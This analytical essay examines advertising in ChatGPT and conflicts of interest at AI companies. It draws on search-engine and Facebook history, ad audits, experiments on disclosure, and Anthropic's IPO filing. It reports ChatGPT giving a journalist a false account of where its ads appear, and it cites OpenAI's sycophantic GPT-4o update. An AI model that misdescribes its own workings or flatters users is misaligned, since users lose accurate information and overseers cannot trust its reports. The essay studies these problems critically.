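The October memo shows the commercial pressure more directly. By then OpenAI knew what had gone wrong in April, and it had a safer model that some users found cold. Turley cited competition as the reason for urgency, and the memo set a target of 5% growth in daily use. Developers can in good faith want more people to use a safer chatbot, since it cannot help people who abandon it. But a team with a growth target has a stronger reason to discount the next tester who says that a popular update feels slightly off.

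## Products funded by advertising: search engines, social media and ChatGPT

Four months after Turley's memo, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Search engines and social networks have relied on advertising for about two decades, so their record is the closest guide to how it may affect a chatbot. People inside companies in both industries saw the danger. Google's founders warned about it before they had any advertisers, and Facebook redesigned its main product in 2018 to make it better for users.

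### Search engines

As doctoral students at Stanford, Sergey Brin and Larry Page described their new search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype returned a study of how phone calls distract drivers when someone searched for "cellular phone". They wrote that a search engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those advertisers.

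Brin and Page also described a major search engine that did not return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to its name, and a better search engine would have made that advertisement unnecessary. This can happen without anyone selling a higher ranking, if engineers are slower to fix faults that bring in revenue.

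Google began selling search advertising in 2000, labelling the advertisements and keeping them apart from other results. The labels later became fainter. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission warned search companies that users were finding advertisements harder to tell from other results. Google later dropped the coloured background behind its advertisements, and by 2020 the label was plain black text. A designer could defend each change as making the page cleaner. But if a company chooses its labels by A/B tests that count clicks on advertisements, it will tend to choose fainter ones, because some people click without realising they are looking at an advertisement.

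The best evidence on ranking concerns Google's services. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its price comparison service prominently in search results while demoting rival services, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The same year, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. He cited a 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. Competition therefore gave Google little financial reason to maintain the quality of its results, although the study does not show that Google made them worse.

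Documents from the American case also show an executive resisting the pressure. During a revenue shortfall in 2019, Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote that his team was "getting too involved with ads for the good of the product and company". Google says its advertising business does not affect its unpaid results. Neither case showed that companies ranked higher in those results because they bought advertisements, which would be the most direct form of the bias Brin and Page predicted.

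### Social media

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to describe what happened next.

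To measure "meaningful" interactions, Facebook gave a like one point, a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. Four long, angry comments on a post therefore counted for more than a hundred likes. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it now reached more people, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

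Facebook may well have made the change sincerely, but it also suited the company, which had been worried about a fall in comments and reshares. In 2020 Facebook weakened part of the formula for posts about politics and health, but according to the Journal, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the fix if that would substantially reduce the new measure. A Facebook executive told the paper that people will find ways to exploit any system of this kind. That is probably true, but it explains the original mistake better than it explains the reluctance to correct it. Similarly, OpenAI made a plausible error with GPT-4o and was slow to correct it once the problem was known.

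Facebook's documents describe the feed before and after a change, while much else in politics was also changing. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts from two versions of their own feed. One was Twitter's usual selection, which favoured posts that people were likely to reply to, share or like. The other showed the latest posts from accounts the user followed.

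Among political posts, 62% in Twitter's selection expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall but did not prefer its political posts. When the researchers ranked posts by whether users said they wanted to see them, anger and hostility fell, but users also saw fewer posts from the other side.

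Engagement was therefore a fair guide to what users wanted in general, but a poor one for a particular kind of content. An average across all posts would have hidden this difference. A non-profit network that ranked posts the same way would presumably have shown users the same angry posts, but advertising gives a company a reason to choose that ranking and keep it.

### How ChatGPT's advertising has grown

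*Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) suggested that chatbots, like the first search engines, might be free of advertising only temporarily. ChatGPT began showing ads less than a year later. In May 2024, Altman had told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and saw them as a "last resort" for OpenAI (Deda, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, 2026).

OpenAI announced its plans for advertising in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that advertisers will not see users' conversations. It also promises that users will always have a way to avoid ads, and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

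Advertisements first appeared in ChatGPT on 9 February, for American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Free users could opt out of ads if they accepted fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Within six weeks, the ads were bringing in $100 million a year on an annualized basis, according to a company spokesperson cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). The annualized figure reached $1 billion by 31 August. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by 21 October ChatGPT carried advertising in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

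The terms changed along with the scale:

| | At launch in February 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | 89 or more |
| Excluded conversations | Those near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics | Political advocacy, personal health problems, emotional distress and serious financial hardship, among others |
| Health, finance and law | No advertisements near regulated topics | Approved American health and finance advertisers; licensed American lawyers |
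| Choice of advertisement | The most relevant one first | An auction that weighs relevance and price |
| Targeting | Topic, past chats and past responses to advertisements | Also advertisers' lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android identifiers |
| Position | Below the answer | Below the answer, and beside generated images |
| Label and separation from the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Advertising on Plus and Pro plans | No | No |

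The rules on sensitive subjects changed the most. In April OpenAI stopped automatically blocking advertisements in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, which reported four changes to the rules between March and August. The August rules still barred advertising by lawyers, but the 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) permits it for licensed professionals in the United States. Approved American companies can also advertise health insurance, medical tests, mortgages and personal loans. In August OpenAI's launch announcement still contained the original, broader exclusion, although the company had updated the page three times.

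OpenAI's new rules for advertising in ChatGPT depend more on the user's situation than on the subject. Someone who asks how mortgages work can see an advertisement, but someone who is about to lose their home should not. This is arguably a more sensible test, since most questions about teeth or tax are harmless, but it is harder to apply because the software has to recognise distress that the user may not state. Some exclusions are specific to chatbots, such as the ban on advertisements in conversations where a user shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

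The changes also made commercial sense. Financial companies' share of American spending on ChatGPT advertisements rose from 2% in April to 13% in September, according to estimates reported by Digiday. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal target for advertising revenue was $2.4 billion for the year.

Under the launch terms for advertising in ChatGPT, relevance alone decided which advertisement came first. OpenAI now uses what its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. The company does not publish its formula, but auctions of this kind usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. If a hotel chain bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a credit card company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.6, the hotel wins by 3.6 to 3.0. It pays $3.33 a click, just enough to beat the card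 company. If the card company had bid $6.50, its score would have been 3.9, and the less relevant advertisement would have won.

Ad targeting in ChatGPT has become more precise. The news site 404 Media bought advertisements there as a test and found that advertisers can upload a list of people they want to reach. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises the test and reports OpenAI's reply that a list must match at least 25,000 users and that advertisers cannot see who matched. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reports in *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей* that advertisements began appearing beside generated images in October. It quotes Zach Edwards, co-founder of the research company DecryptAds, who compares OpenAI's approach to slowly boiling a frog.

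Not every change to ChatGPT's advertising favoured advertisers. In the original American test, personalisation was on by default (MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026)). Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) describes a system that offers users a choice before personalised advertising begins. Users who do nothing keep getting advertisements based only on the current topic, their rough location and their device.

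This growth in advertising makes the conflict of interest more serious by Thompson's criteria, because more money is now at stake and the subjects include people's health and savings. The growth is not by itself a distortion of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI pursued it openly, and unconscious bias is not needed to explain why a company sells more of a profitable product.

### Who sees the advertisements

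Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of ChatGPT's advertising in August 2026. They created 91 accounts that simulated people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. Across more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts, the accounts received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

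Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so an extra $30,000 would lower the odds by about 45%. The researchers found no significant link with race, though they had too few accounts to rule one out.

The audit cannot show what caused the income gap. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, the system may have valued some users differently, or the accounts' conversations may have developed differently. If the pattern holds for real users, any harm from advertising would fall more heavily on people with less money, who are also less likely to pay for a plan without ads. Three of the four researchers also wrote about the work for the Brookings Institution, a think tank (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa's *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026)).

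About 3% of the audit's conversations carried an advertisement. Deda, who works for the marketing software company SE Ranking, found a rate of 26% in 50,006 American prompts collected on 23 July. The higher rate is unsurprising because Deda used only prompts with a commercial purpose, such as comparing products. In the healthcare category the rate was 29%, against 2.6% in Google's AI Mode, though the Google figure rests on only 91 advertisements. Search Engine Journal points out that the healthcare prompts were commercial queries, not descriptions of symptoms, so the 29% figure does not show that OpenAI broke its own rules.

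The audit did confirm that OpenAI kept one of its promises, to separate advertisements clearly from the text of the answers. But advertising can influence an answer even when the two are displayed separately.

### Whether the answers have changed

Deda's data come closest to testing this. ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website as a source for the answer above the advertisement in 3.6% of cases. It mentioned the brand in 4.4% of answers, and cited the exact page the advertiser was promoting 12 times in 12,974. In Google's AI Mode, advertisers' websites appeared among the sources about three times as often.

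These figures make crude favouritism unlikely. If buying an advertisement reliably put a company into the answer, far more advertisers would have appeared there. But Deda had no comparison without advertising, so the 4.4% could be higher or lower than it would have been if those companies had bought no advertisements.

Even a high figure would have been hard to interpret. OpenAI's system chooses advertisements to suit the conversation, so an answer that recommends Booking.com might attract an advertisement for Booking.com. The overlap would then exist because the answer influenced the choice of advertisement. A low figure would not rule out problems either. Brin and Page worried about a search engine that left out an unwelcome study, and counting how often advertisers appear would not detect such an omission.

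The marketing agency Seer Interactive claimed to have found a "smoking gun". Its *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* (2026) reports that the visibility of brands in ChatGPT's answers began to shift on 1 December 2025, before the January announcement. The timing is weak evidence because OpenAI changes ChatGPT constantly, and in December its staff were working urgently on the chatbot's quality under Altman's "code red".

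A proper test would give ChatGPT the same questions with and without advertising and compare the answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) did not include such a test, but it shows that one would be difficult because ChatGPT often recommends different products when asked the same question again. The researchers put each of 117 real requests for product advice to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times. They compared pairs of answers by dividing the number of products in both by the number in either. ChatGPT's average was 0.178, which means that if each answer named five products, about one and a half would appear in both.

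That is a lower bound, because the audit counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, with so much random variation, users could not detect a small commercial bias from a handful of conversations. If advertising raised the share of answers naming a certain brand from 10% to 12%, researchers would need about 3,800 answers with advertising and 3,800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

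Researchers would also have to use the website that consumers use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to the website and, a fraction of a second later, to OpenAI's programming interface. On average, the two sets of answers shared only 12% of their sources. Many laboratory tests of sponsored recommendations used programming interfaces, so their results may not apply to ChatGPT. Comparing free users with Plus subscribers, who see no advertisements, would be easier, but OpenAI may give the two groups different models.

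The audit found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, with phrases such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. This difference could matter if the answers ever became biased, because a stated preference sounds like advice from a friend and leaves the reader less choice than a list of options.

Users cannot rely on ChatGPT to explain its own advertising. In *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, a journalist at the trade magazine AdExchanger asked why no advertisements had appeared, and ChatGPT replied that they were shown only on mobile phones. OpenAI told the magazine that this was untrue. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says more generally that users cannot check for subtle changes without access to the training data or methods.

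OpenAI could also keep its promise and still let advertising revenue shape the answers. Suppose the company tests two versions of a model. Users like them equally, but one names more brands and steers more conversations towards shopping, and so earns 3% more from advertising. If a manager chooses that version, no advertiser has influenced any answer, but ChatGPT has become more commercial because of advertising. OpenAI also promises to optimise answers for what is most helpful. That would rule this out if the company could measure helpfulness directly, but it has to rely on proxies such as ratings and return visits.

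Nothing published shows that this has happened. But it is the route that people acting in good faith would most easily miss, and it became somewhat more likely in December, when Brockman told staff to use time-discounted revenue to guide their decisions.

### The case against advertising and the case for it

Anthropic argues that even separate advertisements reward engagement, and that advertising tends to expand once it becomes part of revenue targets and product plans. It adds that developers do not yet understand well how the goals they set for a model turn into specific behaviour, so an advertising incentive could have unpredictable results. AdExchanger reports that a researcher who resigned from OpenAI after the launch warned in the New York Times that people tell ChatGPT about their medical fears and religious doubts, and that nobody has the tools to understand how advertising might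 exploit this.

Anthropic predicted that advertising would expand, and ChatGPT's first ten months of advertising support this. ChatGPT's advertising now has revenue targets, more categories, more precise targeting and a new position beside images. Anthropic also predicted that advertising would blur boundaries that were once clear, and the evidence for this is mixed. The exclusion of regulated topics has weakened, but advertisements have so far stayed separate from answers. OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that it will look for "more native" ways for businesses to reach users, which could make that separation harder to maintain. Qiu and Mei note that Google already places some advertisements inside its AI Overviews.

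The argument about time is plausible but less certain. An hour of idle conversation earns OpenAI little if nobody clicks or buys, but more conversations mean more chances to show an advertisement. Digiday reports a New Street Research forecast that the number of commercial chats will grow more than eightfold by 2030, while the share of chats carrying advertisements will rise only from 20% to 28%. On those figures, most of the growth would have to come from more people using ChatGPT or from people using it more often. OpenAI's promise covers time spent in ChatGPT but not how often people return.

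Anthropic has also used this case to win customers, attacking OpenAI's plans in a Super Bowl commercial. Its claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is overstated, because Anthropic earns more from longer answers when it charges by usage. The company also has not permanently ruled out advertising, and says only that it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit the decision.

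OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who cannot or will not pay. A free service benefits many users without a subscription, and economic models that compare advertising with subscriptions support part of this argument. But so far advertising has covered little of the cost. Even at Cyber Monday's record rate, a quarter's advertising revenue would equal only about 7% of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss. Investors still cover most of the gap, and they will expect advertising or something else to replace their funding.

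The company's second argument is that biasing the answers would be foolish, because people use ChatGPT only if they trust it. OpenAI said in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements, and in August that the measures remained strong, but it has published no figures. Such measures can detect advertising that annoys people but not a bias that people do not notice, like the hidden advertisements in Tang and colleagues' study.

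OpenAI has as clear an interest in this argument as Anthropic does, because it is preparing for a possible share sale and needs new revenue. University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether the company's voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to its business. Advertising is not central yet, at about 6% of revenue on its best day, so the first ten months were a fairly easy test of those safeguards.

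The pressure may increase because the advertisements do not work very well. Digiday reports that a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze found that American shops earned $0.89 per visit from paid links in ChatGPT, compared with $2.45 for Google Search. Only 0.37% of the ChatGPT visits led to a purchase. OpenAI can try to close that gap by matching advertisements to conversations more accurately, which would also help users. Deda found that about one advertisement in seven was no closer to the user's question than one picked at random. Making the answers themselves more favourable to buying would also raise sales, but outsiders would find this harder to detect.

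### An assistant that shops by itself

OpenAI's newest product, an assistant called "Dots", makes it harder to keep advertisements separate from answers. Dots acts without waiting for a request. It learns a user's preferences, suggests things to do, and can buy what it predicts the user needs. In December OpenAI added it to every ChatGPT Plus account, with purchases available only in the United States at first. The user has to approve each purchase with a fingerprint, a face scan or something similar.

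Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI was "focused on the organic experience before considering how ad placements could appear". OpenAI does not use the information a dot holds about its owner to target advertisements elsewhere. The spokesperson's answer does not rule out advertisements in dots themselves. Plus currently has no advertisements, so putting them in dots would bring them to a plan that people pay for partly to avoid them. OpenAI could do that without breaking its original promise, as long as some other paid plan remained free of advertisements.

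When an advertisement appears below an answer, the user can compare the two. But a shopping assistant may suggest only one product, so an advertiser would have to influence the suggestion itself to affect the purchase. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, told Digiday that she expects advertisements aimed at AI agents to emerge from 2027. She also said that OpenAI should have to disclose the incentives behind any it sells.

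In September, OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses, and ChatGPT users can now reach a company's agent through a labelled advertisement. A dot cannot yet deal with these agents directly. OpenAI says a dot currently weighs price, availability and reviews against the user's budget. The company has not disclosed how much weight each factor gets, so outsiders have no baseline for detecting a change if payment later becomes a factor.

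## Disclosure: what it has been shown to do, and what AI developers disclose

Outsiders cannot know how much weight a shopping assistant gives to payment unless the company tells them, so an obvious remedy is to require disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah's *The Limits of Transparency* points out that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. Disclosure is cheap, and nobody has to give up any income. But in several experiments, disclosure left the people it was supposed to protect worse off.

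### Advice about jars of coins

For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid 147 students to act as either advisers or estimators of the value of jars of coins. An adviser examined each jar closely and suggested a value. An estimator saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and guessed its value. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full.

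Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators with the second kind of adviser saw a note about the adviser's pay, in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion, and others did not. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
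|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, so estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra bias, and their errors grew significantly. The changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers). Learning the true values in the last three rounds did not help the estimators either, though three rounds gave them little time to learn.

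*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may do it strategically, because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel morally licensed to do it because the listener has been warned.

Both reasons apply to advisers who bias their advice knowingly. Advisers were also paid for accurate private estimates, and these hardly differed between the two groups with a conflict. Their advice was about $3 above their own estimates when the conflict was hidden and about $7 above when it was disclosed, so most of the extra bias was deliberate. A developer acting in good faith would not deliberately bias its chatbot's answers, but its staff could still become less careful once users are told to check them.

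Participants in the experiment tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so an estimator who discounted inflated advice could end up less accurate. Cain's second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a hidden one, and $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. This time disclosure did lead estimators to discount the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate, but the advice they had to correct was about $19,000 higher than when the conflict was hidden.

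Correcting for a known bias is hard even when people are told its direction. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in a stated direction, up or down. Students' answers still moved towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. A vaguer warning modelled on financial firms' small print did no better.

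### When advisers can refuse the conflict

Advisers in these experiments could not turn down the payment that created the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine dots. The people advised earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the truth, and advisers earned up to $10 if the estimate was too high.

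In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisers could not avoid the conflict, and disclosing it again made their advice worse. Their advice was on average 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 too high without it.

In the second experiment, 101 advisers could choose between the conflicted payment and $5 for an accurate estimate. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted payment. When they had to disclose their choice, only 33% did, and their advice was on average 8 dots too high, down from 62. The share of estimates within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%. Refusing the conflicted payment cost advisers money on average, and about three quarters of those who refused it gave an ethical reason.

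A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, made disclosure optional for some of them. With no disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was optional. Optional disclosure may have worked well because the researchers told the people being advised whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Chatbot users are not told when a company leaves facts out.

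Disclosure protected people here because advisers changed what they did. The listeners did not need to become better at correcting biased advice.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had a reputation to protect, again using jars of coins. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is a more plausible substitute for disclosure when a chatbot writes code, which users can test, than when it gives personal advice.

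Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They write that bias in medicine is often unintentional, so a conflict of interest is still dangerous after it is disclosed. The same is true of an AI company whose staff believe in their product. Users who learn that the company sells advertising may look for a lie, find none, and conclude that the answers are sound.

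### Payments to doctors and labels on articles

Since 2014, a public American database required by the Sunshine Act has listed what drug and device companies pay individual doctors. Few patients seem to use it. When Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017) surveyed American adults, about two thirds of those who could be matched to a doctor had seen one who took industry money in the past year. Only 5% of all the people surveyed knew whether their own doctor had taken such money.

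Doctors may pay more attention to such laws than patients do. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) studied a 2009 Massachusetts disclosure law by comparing doctors in border counties with doctors just across the state line. Prescriptions fell in all three drug classes they examined, and the researchers suggest that doctors had begun to monitor themselves. An earlier study of laws in Maine and West Virginia found little or no effect on prescribing, so the Massachusetts result may not hold everywhere.

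Kanter and colleagues (2019) found that the national database was associated with lower trust even in doctors who had taken no payments. If disclosure has a similar effect in AI, the first company to publish how it uses customers' ratings could lose users to a rival that uses them the same way but doesn't disclose it.

Labels on sponsored content have tended to work poorly because readers miss them. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a paid article on a news page, with labels that varied in wording and position, and only 17 recognised it as advertising. Many people also overlooked the advertising in Tang and colleagues' chatbot despite a notice, and the "sponsored" label in the e-book experiment made little difference. Labels are still useful to researchers and regulators, who can count them, but they would be a poor defence for a developer whose model doesn't mention the sponsorship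 in its answer.

### What AI developers publish

AI companies publish system cards, reports that accompany new models and describe their abilities and safety test results. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should behave. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes full effect at the start of 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

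The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) objects that both laws were written to address catastrophes. They are poorly suited to slower harms, such as a chatbot deepening a teenager's delusions. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident on the day it launched.

Outsiders could better judge whether revenue had shaped a model if they knew how the company chose it over other versions, how much users' ratings counted in training, and how closely revenue targets depend on usage.

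| Document | Main readers | Choice between versions | Weight of user feedback | Revenue and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Customers and researchers | Scores for released models, not usually for rejected versions | Not usually given | Not usually given |
| Public rules for behaviour | Users and software developers | The behaviour the company wants, not the tests that decide a launch | Not given | Not given |
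| SB 53 frameworks and incident reports | The public and state officials | Covers catastrophic risks only | Not required | Not required |
| OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update | Users | Kinds of test, with few results | Confirms that ratings became a reward signal, but not their weight | Not given |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Investors | None reported in press coverage | None reported in press coverage | Detailed figures for revenue and customers, but no reported internal targets |

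OpenAI's account is the most informative of these documents about a model's training, but the company wrote it only after users had ridiculed the update. It still left out the update's effect on return visits, which employees later revealed.

### A prospectus written for investors

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 shows how much a company will reveal when the law requires it. It lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also estimates in the filing that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, possibly including rivals training their own models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion in nine months, that is roughly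 $2 billion, which gives some idea of what strict enforcement might cost.

The filing also shows how much Anthropic's revenue depends on use. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that usage charges made up 83% of revenue in the first half of the year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many computing costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave the company short of cash. The same article notes that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the filing as saying that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. Investors can therefore see that the people making those judgement calls have a financial reason to approve a release.

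The prospectus also shows why individual users matter to Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic calls consumers a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude recommend it at work. Pleasing them is worth more than their own subscriptions, so Anthropic has some of the same reasons as OpenAI to want an agreeable chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that the effects of regular use on mental health and social behaviour are "not yet fully understood".

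Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that an earlier draft of the filing left out how much the company spends on safety research. Anthropic had said separately that this work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to also file a "Public Risk Statement" disclosing who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti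 says those reports describe effort rather than results. Chakravorti also runs the register of AI harms that the proposal draws on, though the gap in the filing is easy to see without the register.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so that it looks as much like a normal company as possible. If so, even a candid disclosure can be slanted towards what its readers want to hear.

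The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares opened 34% above the sale price. Buyers may have read the risks carefully and decided the price was fair. But shareholders worry about harm to users only if it eventually costs the company money, so users can't rely on them to act on their behalf.

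Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on Anthropic's first day of trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The promise may well be sincere, but people can bend to such pressure without noticing it.

### Questions that companies could answer

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of American consumer protection agencies, lists more specific questions for AI companies. It asks whether a company has run A/B tests to measure how sycophantic behaviour affects growth, retention or paid subscriptions, and what it found. It also asks how the company keeps measures of accuracy separate from measures of user satisfaction in training, how it separates revenue from safety decisions, and whether executives' pay depends on user growth, revenue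 per user or daily messages. Companies don't have to answer, since the list only suggests possible inquiries.

Anthropic's prospectus partly answers Georgetown's question about pay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Amodei's 2025 package was worth about $18 million, mostly in shares and options. The awards it describes vest over time, with no mention of user numbers, but their value still depends on growth. At the end of 2025 Amodei held 1.7 million unvested share units worth $30 million. At the price of November's share sale, the same number of shares would be worth about $143 million. "Not at all" could therefore be a literally correct answer to Georgetown's question and still leave out the main incentive.

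A useful disclosure would concentrate on decisions that the company could have made differently. For each major update, it could report:

- the measures that the company used to choose between versions, with scores for the winner and the runner-up, including any on which the winner did worse;
- each reward signal based on users' ratings or behaviour, and how the model scores for accuracy and sycophancy when trained without it;
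- any usage or revenue targets set for the people who approved the launch;
- testers' objections, and why managers overruled them.

The second item includes a comparison because a signal's weight can be a misleading measure of its influence. Suppose a developer gives users' ratings a weight of 0.1 and accuracy a weight of 0.9. If one answer scores 10 points higher on ratings and another scores 1 point higher on accuracy, ratings give the first answer an advantage of 1.0 in reward and accuracy gives the second an advantage of 0.9, so the first answer wins despite the smaller weight on ratings.

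Meta's researchers published results for models trained with and without users' heart reactions, which shows that developers can make such comparisons. Training an extra version costs money, but developers only have to repeat the last stage of training. That version would also partly substitute for an undistorted system, which nobody has built.

### Who would read it

Most users would not read such a report, and those who did could not use it to work out how much to trust an answer about their marriage. The students in Cain and Moore's study could not correct for a bias even when they knew its direction. If a company published the report mainly as a warning, it would shift responsibility to users, who can't do much with the information, and staff might feel freer to launch a doubtful update because users had been warned.

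Researchers, journalists and business customers could do more with these disclosures. A bank choosing between two chatbots could ask why one company launched a version that scored worse for accuracy than the runner-up. Researchers could test the model for weaknesses the company's own testers reported. A few such readers might be enough to affect a company's decisions. Similarly, doctors in Massachusetts seem to have changed their prescribing even though few patients are likely to have looked anything up.

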